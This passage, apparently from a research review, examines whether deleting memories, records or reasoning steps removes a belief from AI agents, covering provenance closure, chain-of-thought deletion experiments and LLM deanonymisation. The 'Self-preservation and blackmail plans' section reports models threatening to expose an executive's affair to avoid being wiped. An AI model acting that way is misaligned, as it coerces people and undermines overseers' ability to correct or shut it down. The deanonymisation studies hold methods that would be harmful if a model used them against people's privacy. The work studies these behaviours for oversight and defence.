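Replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens per episode. Starting again from nothing took 1,235, but the fairer comparison is with a program that starts again and reuses the cache for the steps before the item arrived, which took 202. Replay's remaining advantage came from the experimenters' software, which could reliably identify the later turns that had nothing to do with the item. Half of the later turns in these episodes were unrelated. If every later turn depended on the item, the advantage disappeared.

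### Deleting a record with everything derived from it

Replay needs a saved starting point and a complete record of what arrived afterwards. Provenance closure needs only the memory program's log of what the model had in view whenever it wrote something. An overseer who deletes a record also deletes everything the log connects to it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, where the logs were complete by design, closure reduced recovery to zero in every tested setting where deleting only the original message had failed.

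Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM around this idea. For each question, it searches past messages for the most similar ones, gives the model at most five of them, and logs them as parents of the reply. The method depends on this small context. If a program always shows the model the previous exchange, as many assistants do, each reply descends from the one before it, and deleting one message would delete the rest of the conversation.

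In a test with 100 invented people, each described by ten facts, DeLLM answered every question about the facts chosen for deletion before it deleted them. Afterward, it answered 2.5% of those questions correctly, about as many as a model with no memory, and still answered all the questions about other facts. An assistant with ordinary memory, asked to remove the same facts, still answered at least 96% of the questions about them.

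DeLLM also did better than searching for messages with a similar meaning and deleting those. On a subset of the invented people, a similarity search matched DeLLM's deletion rate only when it removed so much that accuracy on the other facts fell to about 26%. However, DeLLM's small context made it less accurate on an existing set of long conversations. It answered 79% of questions correctly with one model and 69% with another, compared with 84% and 76% when the models had the whole conversation.

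Closure becomes expensive when the model has many turns in view. According to *Forget the Lineage*, if users delete a random fraction $p$ of all turns, a memory written from $f$ turns survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

When users delete 1% of turns, a memory written from 4 turns has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for one written from 100 turns. The researchers compared two ways of using the same model to write memories. In one, it summarised whole sessions with earlier memories in view, and in the other, it wrote facts from four turns at a time. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answers, using only questions whose evidence had not been deleted.

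| | Whole sessions | Four turns at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories lost when users delete 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deletion | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Writing from small windows therefore meant that deletion removed far fewer memories, and it also improved the answers. Real memory programs may not use such small windows. In a run of mem0 with 60 messages, closure left only 3 of 130 memories, because mem0 shows the model recent messages each time it writes a memory.

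One way to delete less is to log only the items that seem to have mattered to each new memory. A version that logged just the three items in the context closest in meaning to each new memory erased 56 objects instead of 526 to forget the 35 planted secrets. No exact secret survived, but the topics of 3 did, and with the larger model the topics of 13 of 71 survived.

Another option is to delete broadly and then rebuild. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws every affected item from use, tries to rebuild the items from the remaining records, and restores only those that pass a set of checks. Because some rebuilt items depend on others, the system must choose a set of repairs that includes those dependencies and is worth the effort.

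One test used records of agents using tools, and the other used long tasks that required memory. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available for use. The new system left none, which follows from its design when the log is complete. After a deletion, it restored to use 22.4% of the items it had classed as repairable in the tool-use test and 5.1% in the memory test. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. In the memory test, many items needed the deleted record as an input, so nothing could replace them.

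Corrections did less damage than deletions. When the overseer supplied a replacement for the faulty record, the system returned 45.1% of repairable items in the tool-use test and 33.1% in the memory test. An overseer who wants to remove a false belief may lose less by correcting it than by deleting it. Correction doesn't help with a true belief, such as the Lyon closure.

All of these methods depend heavily on the log. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of its links, 17.7% of the affected items remained in use, and removing 5% raised this to 61.8%. One missing link can hide a summary and everything the agent later wrote from it.

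### Descendants or re-derivation?

None of the failures in these tests is a clear case of re-derivation. Gemini worked from its own replies, and the redacted agents from their notes. Agents that were only told to forget still had the item in their context, and the models that rebuilt codes worked from parts of those codes.

The test designs largely guaranteed this. Nobody can infer a random door code from other messages, so it makes a good secret for tracing copies. Yao and colleagues also ran every probing question on an agent that had never received the item, and dropped any question this agent appeared to answer. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it would also exclude any item the agent could have worked out for itself. *MemCut*, in which other messages supported each secret, remains much better evidence of re-derivation.

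The guarantees have the same limit as the tests. Yao and colleagues state that replay does not cover facts correlated with the deleted item. *Forget the Lineage* proves that memories outside the closure contain no information about a deleted message, but the proof assumes that the original messages are independent. If Alice mentions her door code in a second message, deleting the first does not remove the code. At Lyon, the assumption fails because the decision to close the plant led to the transfers, the end of the lease and the production plan.

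If the overseer replays the last four steps there without the closure sentence, the agent can infer the closure from the paperwork during the replay, as its twin would.

Rebuilding deleted memories carries a similar risk. After closure removes a contaminated summary of the Lyon files, the program may ask the model to summarise the surviving paperwork. The new summary could state that the plant is closing, even though the log would list only permitted records as its parents. A future agent would then find the belief already written down. To meet the absence standard, the overseer would have to check each rebuilt memory's meaning as well as its parents.

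The main results in *AfterDeleteBench* and from Yao and colleagues also come from small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on items that the experimenters placed in constructed episodes. A stronger model might copy more or less into its notes, so the exact rates may not hold for commercial agents. Repeating the tests with a stronger model would still reveal little about re-derivation, because even a perfect reasoner cannot infer a random code.

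## Deleting a step of reasoning

When an experiment deletes a thought from a reasoning trace, the model usually still has the premises that led to it. Such experiments therefore come closer to true re-derivation than most memory experiments do.

Suppose the Lyon agent is working out its reply to the chair supplier and writes, "The lease ends on 30 June. The company has rented no new site. So the plant is closing." A filter deletes the last sentence and has the model continue. The model writes each new sentence from its context, which still includes the lease, the lack of a new site and the rest of the paperwork, so it is still likely to write that the plant is closing.

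If the filter acts only after the model has written ten more sentences, some of these may be derived from the closure sentence. Deleting everything from the closure sentence onwards removes them from the trace. The deleted text has no influence on the remaining KV cache, because the model computes each token's vectors only from that token and the ones before it. If the belief then returns, the model has read a surviving copy, recalled it from its weights or derived it again.

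### Steps with more than one support

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a reasoning trace affects the final answer. Earlier researchers, including Lanham and colleagues (2023), had often interrupted a model partway through its reasoning and made it answer immediately, which gave it no chance to write a missing step later. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues instead had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it.

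The experiment used ten hard maths problems and a model with 14 billion parameters, whose traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt changed the answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. One likely reason is that earlier text often determines which calculations come next, so a model that loses a calculation repeats it.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model could also get 19 by converting the number to decimal, 419,430. The conclusion is overdetermined because either method is enough to reach it.

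In practice, the model relied more on one route than the other. It began by working towards 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell until the thirteenth sentence, when the model decided to convert to decimal. It noticed the leading zero only after the conversion had given 19. Deleting the thirteenth sentence would therefore have made the right answer much less likely, although the other route was available from the start. A belief can logically have several ground sets even if a particular model reliably uses only one.

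Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully deal with overdetermined steps. It checks that the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the deleted one, but the deleted idea can still return ten sentences later. The deletion will then seem to have had little effect, even if the idea matters a great deal.

### Removing a thought until it stays away

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this problem by removing an idea again each time it comes back. They call the number of removals an idea takes its resilience. Their algorithm works as follows:

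1. Cut the trace just before the chosen sentence and have the model write the rest again.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the one removed.
3. If the two are similar enough, count one return, cut the trace at the new sentence and have the model continue from there.
4. Stop when no later sentence is similar enough, or when the count reaches a set limit.

Suppose the closure sentence is the third in the Lyon agent's trace. After the first deletion, the model writes in its seventh sentence that Lyon must be shutting down. After the second, it writes in its twelfth sentence that the site has no future. After the third, the idea doesn't return. The algorithm gives a score of 2 because it counts returns, which are always one fewer than deletions.

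The algorithm also makes it possible to measure the effect of an idea that is completely absent. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence, $T_i, T_{i+1}, \dots$ the sentences that the model writes from that point in a new continuation, and $A$ the action at the end. The ordinary measure of importance compares two probability distributions over actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

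Here $p(A)$ is the distribution when the sentence stays, $A'$ is the action in a new continuation, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

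$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

### Self-preservation and blackmail plans

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a test scenario from Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an agent that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, the firm's new technology chief, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair.

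The researchers used four open models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the resulting actions into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Another model labelled each sentence by its role in the reasoning, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

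Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, scoring about 1 to 4. Removing them completely had almost no effect on the action, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model had only two possible actions and chose blackmail half the time, a divergence of this size would change its blackmail rate by two to four percentage points.

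Planning statements, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair, were harder to remove than other kinds of sentence, and removing them had a larger effect. In 2026 slides on the work, the researchers report the same pattern for sentences that identify leverage. The categories differed little on the ordinary measure, and the difference appeared only when the researchers required an idea to stay absent from the rest of the trace.

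One deletion may not be enough even for an idea with a low resilience score. If an idea returned with the same probability $q$ after every removal, its expected score would be $q/(1-q)$. A score of 1 would correspond to a 50% chance of returning, and a score of 4 to an 80% chance. By this rough calculation, a filter that deleted a self-preservation statement once would fail at least half the time.

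Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations and that the decision to blackmail comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. Inserting self-preservation statements into the traces also hardly changed the rate of blackmail, which supports this view. But a motive can affect the decision without being stated in the trace. The email announcing the wipe stays in the prompt, and the prompt includes an instruction for Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The experiment therefore shows that the statements have little effect given that prompt, but it doesn't show that the threat of being wiped has little effect. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether models try to preserve themselves.

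The larger effect of plans is also not very surprising, because a plan to threaten Kyle is nearly part of threatening him, and a trace in which no such plan ever appears is unlikely to end in a threat. Such traces may also be unusual in other ways, for example because the model never paid much attention to the affair. We therefore can't tell from this measure exactly how much blackmail a filter would prevent by deleting the plan. The measure does suggest that an overseer will have the most trouble deleting the thoughts that matter most, since the model can still see the emails that support the plan.

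### Replacing a thought

An overseer might replace the deleted thought with a better one, such as "But is this ethical?" Macar and colleagues tested sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, or that asked the model to pause or question its approach. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model at a different point. They compared these with sentences the model itself produced at the point of insertion, sampling many possible next sentences and choosing one with the intended meaning.

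The foreign sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little, while the model's own sentences changed it much more and in some cases eliminated it. Results were similar in a second scenario, about whistleblowing. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion.

| Source of the sentence | No effect, blackmail | Change of plan, blackmail | No effect, whistleblowing | Change of plan, whistleblowing |
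|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, sentences the model hadn't written changed its immediate plan nearly as often as its own sentences did, but the final action rarely changed. The most likely explanation is that the model returned to its earlier plan as it continued to reason from the same emails. An overseer who looks only at the next few sentences could think a replacement had worked when it hadn't.

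The model's own sentences may not work better than handwritten ones on every kind of task. On maths problems, 32.3% of the model's sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2% of the handwritten ones. The method also works only if the model sometimes produces the thought the overseer wants. If the model never doubts the plan at that point, the overseer has no sentence of doubt to choose.

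The slides suggest that a model overwrites a foreign sentence because it seems irrelevant or unlike the model's own writing. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, offer evidence against the second reason. They altered the traces of four open models and asked the models whether anyone had changed the traces. The models did about as well with another model's traces as with their own, so they seem to have had no special ability to recognize their own style. They were better at spotting irrelevant text. When told that someone had added an irrelevant step to a trace, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

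The models were much worse at noticing deletions. Even with the second half of a trace missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. When told that a single step had been deleted, the models found the gap in fewer than 10% of cases. These models had been warned that their reasoning might have been changed, and without a warning they performed at chance. A model can therefore recover a deleted thought by reasoning from the remaining text, without noticing the deletion. Napa and colleagues could not test leading commercial models, which may be better at spotting changes, because their developers don't let outsiders supply part of a reasoning trace.

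### Recovering from damaged reasoning

Other researchers have damaged traces more heavily to see whether models still reach the right answer. The largest of these tests, by Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used nine open models and more than 1,100 maths, science and logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each trace at one of five points, discarded everything after it, and usually changed the last remaining step or added a new one. For example, they replaced the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia or added a false mathematical claim. The model then continued from the resulting trace eight times.

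The models nearly always recovered. Usually, at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer, although the smallest model did worse. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with time to reason between them.

These tests measure whether the model reaches the correct answer again, not whether it restores a particular deleted sentence. But an early cut removes about 90% of the trace, including most of the steps towards the answer. The model can work out those steps again because the problem is still in the prompt and was already within its ability. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a belief returns when the overseer has also deleted its premises.

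Recovery depended more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that started it. When the strongest model continued the weakest model's traces, it succeeded on 97.1% of problems, compared with 65.3% when the weakest continued its own. Filters and other deletions therefore need testing on the strongest model that might run the agent.

Models also recovered better when more of their own reasoning came before the disruption. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting text at different points in the traces of small models. One model recovered in 44% of cases when the text came at the start, and in 62% to 67% when it came later. This suggests that a late deletion may be harder to maintain than an early one, because more earlier reasoning remains to support the deleted step.

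Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Paraphrasing a trace removed many of these expressions, and the models continued in the more confident style. Of the seven changes, paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, although a manual check found that it preserved the meaning. An overseer who rewrites a trace to hide a deletion may therefore make the agent's reasoning worse in ways unrelated to the deleted belief.

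### Removing a hint too late

In the blackmail experiment, the researchers deleted conclusions and kept the premises. Macar and colleagues also removed a premise and kept the reasoning it had shaped.

Researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points and, for each, selected a reasoning trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with increasingly long parts of the trace.

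The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the old reasoning was kept, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had seen a hint.

The model continued from later steps that were based on the hint and had not been deleted. This differs from re-derivation, in which the model would have inferred from independent grounds that a professor favoured B. Replaying the reasoning without the hint would remove the influence of those later steps, but it can't prevent re-derivation.

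Both problems can occur in the same trace. Suppose the Lyon agent reads the closure sentence, writes 20 sentences of reasoning, and then loses both the closure sentence and every line that mentions it. The remaining lines may still hint at a closure, perhaps because they show that the agent chose to look up the lease and not the order book. Those hints might lead the agent to infer the closure again from the paperwork.

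### When later reasoning gets shorter

Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, found that agents reasoned more briefly after a language model rewrote their earlier reasoning as short notes. If models worked out again whatever an editor removed, their later reasoning should have become longer. The study compared 172 pairs of continuations, one from the original reasoning and one from the notes. Later reasoning was 32.0% shorter at the median with the notes (95% interval 24.3% to 38.8%), and it was shorter in 151 pairs. The agents completed their tasks about equally often, in 165 of 174 runs with the original reasoning and 166 with the notes.

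But the rewriting was designed to preserve beliefs. Hristov instructed the rewriter to keep every fact, number, doubt and conclusion that bore on the decision, along with rejected options and the next action. The same model then checked the rewrites in a separate call, and Hristov excluded any history containing a rewrite that failed. He left the agents' instructions, user messages, tool calls and tool results unchanged.

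In one example, an agent was choosing between vaccination plans V1 to V5, and the rewriter shortened a passage of its reasoning from 152 words to 41. The shortened notes kept the conclusions that V1 failed because it had only one site, that the other four plans had enough sites, and that the agent lacked data on reliability and risk. They also kept the decision to simulate the four remaining plans. The rewriter mainly removed the agent's commentary as it went through the list. The agent didn't need to work out its conclusions again because they were still in the notes.

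The result is therefore weak evidence against re-derivation. Hristov did not run the relevant test, which would have compared rewriting with plain deletion, but he did compare rewriting with paraphrases of roughly the original length. The paraphrases hardly changed the length of later reasoning (a median increase of 0.7%), but successful runs fell from 68 to 59 out of 69. Like von Recum and colleagues' results, this suggests that rewording can do harm even when the editor means to keep the content.

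In a small set of successful coding runs, Hristov found that one model rechecked its solution at length in 61.1% of runs with the original reasoning and in none with the notes. This may still be useful to an overseer, because a model that rechecks less has fewer opportunities to come across a deleted belief. To test this, researchers could delete the same conclusion from both versions of a trace, leave its premises in place, and count how often it returned. If it returned less often with the notes, a terse style might make deletions last longer, but it would also give the model fewer chances to catch mistakes.

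### How to recognise a returning thought

The resilience algorithm depends on software that decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. Macar and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the lists. This measures how alike the sentences are, not whether one follows from the other. "The plant is closing" and "the plant is not closing" may score as similar because they share a topic and most of their words. "Nobody will be there after June" may score lower, though the supplier could learn just as much from it.

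The algorithm also compares one sentence at a time. If the Lyon agent writes "production stops in June" and, five lines later, "and it won't restart anywhere in Lyon", the two sentences together restore most of the deleted sentence's content, but neither may resemble it closely enough to count as a match.

The threshold can also cause errors in the other direction, by counting unrelated sentences as similar. Macar and colleagues counted sentences as similar if they scored above the median. In *Thought Anchors*, this was the median for all pairs of sentences in the data, so half of all pairs counted as similar. If *Thought Branches* used the same threshold and each of ten unrelated sentences had an even chance of passing it, at least one would pass 99.9% of the time ($1 - 0.5^{10}$). The low scores for self-preservation suggest that false matches were much rarer than that, perhaps because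 those sentences have distinctive wording. Plans mention Kyle, the emails and the deadline, as does much of the rest of the trace, so false matches may explain some of the plans' higher resilience.

A sentence's position could also affect its score. The algorithm moves forward through the trace, so an idea near the start has more later text in which to return. Comparing categories at similar positions and having people check a sample of the matches would show how much of the difference between categories comes from the method.

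### Thoughts that never appear in the trace

Even a perfect detector can find only what the model writes. In the hint experiment, the model's answers depended on a hint that its traces never mentioned, so an overseer who searched those traces for the professor's opinion would find nothing to delete. Likewise, a resilience score of zero means only that an idea stopped appearing in the text, and the idea may still influence the model.

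Much of the influence may remain in the trace in another form. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. Its reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the names affected which other points it included, such as whether a candidate was overqualified. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. Deleting every sentence about overqualification would also remove legitimate reasoning, so the overseer would do better to remove the name from the résumé.

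This problem is probably smaller when the task is hard. Macar and colleagues point out that a model working on a complex problem often has to write down its goals and conclusions, because it can't do all the computation in a single pass through the network. The Lyon agent might need to write out its reasoning to infer the closure from three scattered documents, but could infer it from a single obvious clue without writing anything.

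The prompt can also affect an action without passing through the written reasoning. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers swapped one thing for another in the instructions to a robot-control model that reasons before it acts. Its success rate fell by 85.8 percentage points to 11.5%. When they replaced its reasoning with reasoning that fitted the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%. That was still 38 points below the original rate, while they had expected a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction was still in the prompt, and it affected the robot's actions even when every step of the written reasoning was right.

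## Inference from clues and world knowledge

Text that never mentions a deleted fact can still reveal it to a reader who knows enough about the world. The Lyon agent connects a lease with a closure only because its model learned in training how factories work. Most experiments on this kind of inference come from privacy research. Researchers remove names, places and dates from people's writing, then ask a language model to work out who the writers are or where they live. The models never received the removed facts, so they stand in for the never-exposed twin. If such a model recovers a fact, deleting it from an agent that runs on that model would fail the absence standard.

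### A city that nobody mentions

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about an intersection on their commute, writing "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions make hook turns, which are right turns from the left-hand lane.

Suppose an agent's memory holds a user's complaint about hook turns and the sentence "the user lives in Melbourne", and the overseer deletes the sentence. Nothing left in the memory mentions Melbourne or Australia. A model that had never come across hook turns would have no reason to connect the complaint with any particular city.

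A model with knowledge of hook turns might start with a probability of 1 in 500 that a user lives in Melbourne. It might also put the probability of mentioning a hook turn at 1 in 50 for Melbourne commuters and 1 in 100,000 for people elsewhere. The complaint would then multiply the odds that the user lives in Melbourne by 2,000, from 1:499 to about 4:1, or a probability of about 80%.

Both models have the same text, so the difference comes entirely from their weights. The second model can infer the deleted belief from the complaint alone. The overseer could delete the complaint, or change "hook turn" to "turn" to remove the clue while keeping the record of the user's annoyance with the junction. But an overseer who doesn't know about hook turns would see no reason to make either change.

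### The impossibility result of Dwork and Naor

A statistical database lets people learn facts about a population, such as averages, while protecting the individuals in it. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to such a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database can't meet this aim in general.

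In their example, a person's exact height is a secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little on its own, but combined with the database it reveals her height.

The proof turns this example into a general recipe. Let $w$ be a string of bits that a user can learn from the database but could not have predicted, such as the answers to a list of questions about the data. Let $y$ be a secret of $\ell$ bits. Someone who knows the whole database prepares a piece of outside information in three steps:

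1. They compute $w$ and choose a secret $y$.
2. They apply a randomness extractor, a function that uses a random seed $s$ to turn $w$ into a string $r$ of $\ell$ bits. To anyone who doesn't know $w$, $r$ looks random.
3. They compare $y$ and $r$ bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. They release the result, $y \oplus r$, along with the seed.

If the secret is 1011 and $r$ is 0110, they release 1101. Without the database, 1101 is equally consistent with every four-bit secret. A user of the database can learn $w$, recompute 0110, and compare it with 1101 in the same way to get 1011. In the height example, the Lithuanian average corresponds to $r$, and "two inches shorter" corresponds to $y \oplus r$.

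Let $A$ be a reader with both the database and the outside information, and $A^*$ a reader with only the outside information. Dwork and Naor show that

$$\Pr[A \text{ finds a secret}] - \Pr[A^* \text{ finds a secret}] \ \ge\ 1 - (\gamma + \mu + \varepsilon + 2^{-\ell}).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length, $\mu$ is the best chance of finding a secret from the published data without outside information, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far $r$ is from perfectly random. When all four terms are small, the first reader almost always succeeds and the second almost never does.

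The result depends on the database being useful. It requires that nobody can guess $w$ in advance with a probability above $2^{-(3\ell+\Upsilon)}$, where $\Upsilon$ is a safety margin, so a 20-bit secret requires more than 60 bits of unpredictable content. Adding noise to the published data does not by itself avoid the result, because a second version of the proof covers users who learn $w$ only approximately. The result also depends on suitable outside information. The theorem proves that such information exists but not that anyone has it, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived".

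In *Differential Privacy*, an earlier paper with the first version of the proof, Dwork explains why encryption can meet a similar aim but databases can't. The recipient of an encrypted message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the legitimate user of a database and the attacker are the same person.

### What the theorem means for an agent

An overseer who deletes text faces the same difficulty. The Lyon agent has to read the lease to deal with the landlord, and the overseer can't allow that while preventing the agent from using the lease to infer the closure.

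The theorem's point about outside information also applies to language agents. Suppose a colleague emails the agent that "the plant whose lease ends in June is closing". The email alone doesn't identify the plant, but with the lease on file the agent learns that it is Lyon. If the remaining text is useful enough, some statement like this could reveal the secret. An overseer can therefore certify a text as safe only against particular background knowledge and particular sources, not against everything an agent might know or later read.

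Deletion can still work if the agent's background knowledge is fixed and the overseer controls what it reads next. The theorem does not rule this out, because its outside information comes from someone who knows both the secret and the database, whereas nobody designed a model's training data around the Lyon plant. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the plant is closing. Anyone can guess the answer at least half the time, and $2^{-\ell}$ is another half, so the guaranteed gap disappears.

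The theorem also does not explain the Melbourne case. Dwork and Naor allow both readers to know general facts about the population, but assume that the published data are safe from anyone who knows only those facts. The hook-turn complaint violates that assumption because general knowledge is enough to infer Melbourne from it. The experiments below mostly show this simpler failure.

### Limiting what one record adds

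In the height example, the database reveals Terry Gross's height even if she isn't in it, so removing her record would not help her. Dwork and Naor therefore recommend differential privacy, which limits how much difference one person's record can make. A randomised procedure $K$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

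$$\Pr[K(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[K(D_2) \in S].$$

(This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem.) Suppose an insurer consults the database and would have a 10% chance of refusing to insure Terry Gross if her record were absent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 11%.

This is close to the twin standard but allows a small difference between the twins, so the Lyon agent could still infer the closure from its paperwork.

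An overseer might try to extend the protection to all the records that support the belief. For a group of $c$ records, the limit becomes $e^{\varepsilon c}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 1.6 for the closure sentence and the four items of paperwork together, but about 55 for 40 records, which gives little protection. Dwork and Naor accept this because they want databases to reveal facts about large groups. But an overseer who needs the absence standard wants to hide a fact however many records support it.

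### Personal details that survive redaction

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models can infer personal details from ordinary writing. They collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand, including location, age, sex and income. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for about 95%.

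They then used a commercial Microsoft tool to mask every place, organisation, date, age, number and type of person it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The masking worked best where the writer had stated the attribute plainly, reducing accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. Where the human labellers had needed to reason, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%. At the hardest level it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were only 13 labels at that level, so the number of correct answers fell from nine to eight.

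*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests redaction tools on invented medical, chatbot and meeting transcripts based on real US census records. GPT-4.1 tries to recover the person's details from each redacted transcript. It succeeds if it finds a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the country are likely to share them.

| How the transcript conveyed the details | Attack succeeds with no redaction | Average after redaction |
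|---|---|---|
| Stated in standard form | 100% | 44% |
| Stated in an unusual form | 98% | 69% |
| Only implied | 32% | 28% |

Most of the tools look for words to mask, so they hardly changed the result for implied details. The starting rate was also only 32%, which means that even with the full transcript, GPT-4.1 could not narrow most people down from hints alone.

### From clues to a name

Recent experiments have also tested whether models can identify a writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the edited summaries to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

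In a larger test without web search, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to redacted accounts among about 89,000 candidates. A model summarised each account, software found the 100 most similar summaries, and two more models chose a match and checked it. The researchers set the threshold for accepting a match so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, and this method found 45.1% of the accounts. A method adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings found 0.1%.

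Another of their tests shows how weak clues add up. They split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, as if each user had two accounts, and kept only the films and opinions. At 90% precision, the method matched the two sets for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both, and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks without being asked, though they did so more often when asked. In the hardest version of the Netflix problem, which had the least data on each person, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

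*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the most detailed test of stronger redaction. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about real people and had 15 configurations of language models, most with web search, try to name the interviewees. The best configurations named 47% to 48% correctly. Wen and Li then redacted 143 of the interviews in several ways and repeated the test with 12 configurations. They chose the 143 from interviews that at least one model had already solved, so the results show the effect of redaction, not how many people are identifiable in general.

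Masking names and other listed entities reduced average accuracy in identifying interviewees from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of them. The masking missed ordinary phrases, such as someone's role mentioned alongside a project and a time span. Removing passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying reduced accuracy to 35.1%, although it changed only 2.64% of the characters.

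### Guesses, stereotypes and memory

A model can give a correct answer without inferring it from the text. If seven in ten writers on a forum are men, a model that always answers "male" will be right 70% of the time without reading anything. A model can also guess from stereotypes about nurses or engineers, for example. GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy on sex in Staab and colleagues' test is therefore less impressive than its 86% accuracy on location, which it had to answer in free text.

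Krčo and colleagues' measure largely avoids this problem, because correctly guessing a common attribute narrows down the population very little. A stereotype isn't enough to name one person out of 89,000 either. But in Wen and Li's test, only 18% to 45% of the names that six of the stronger configurations proposed were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high confidence. An agent that acts on a wrong guess can still cause harm, even though the deleted belief has not returned.

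The test material may also have been in the models' training data. Staab and colleagues looked for memorised comments and found only a few common links and quotations. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit. They argue that memory can't explain all of their results, because their method improved when a model reasoned for longer. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since longer reasoning could also help a model use what it remembers.

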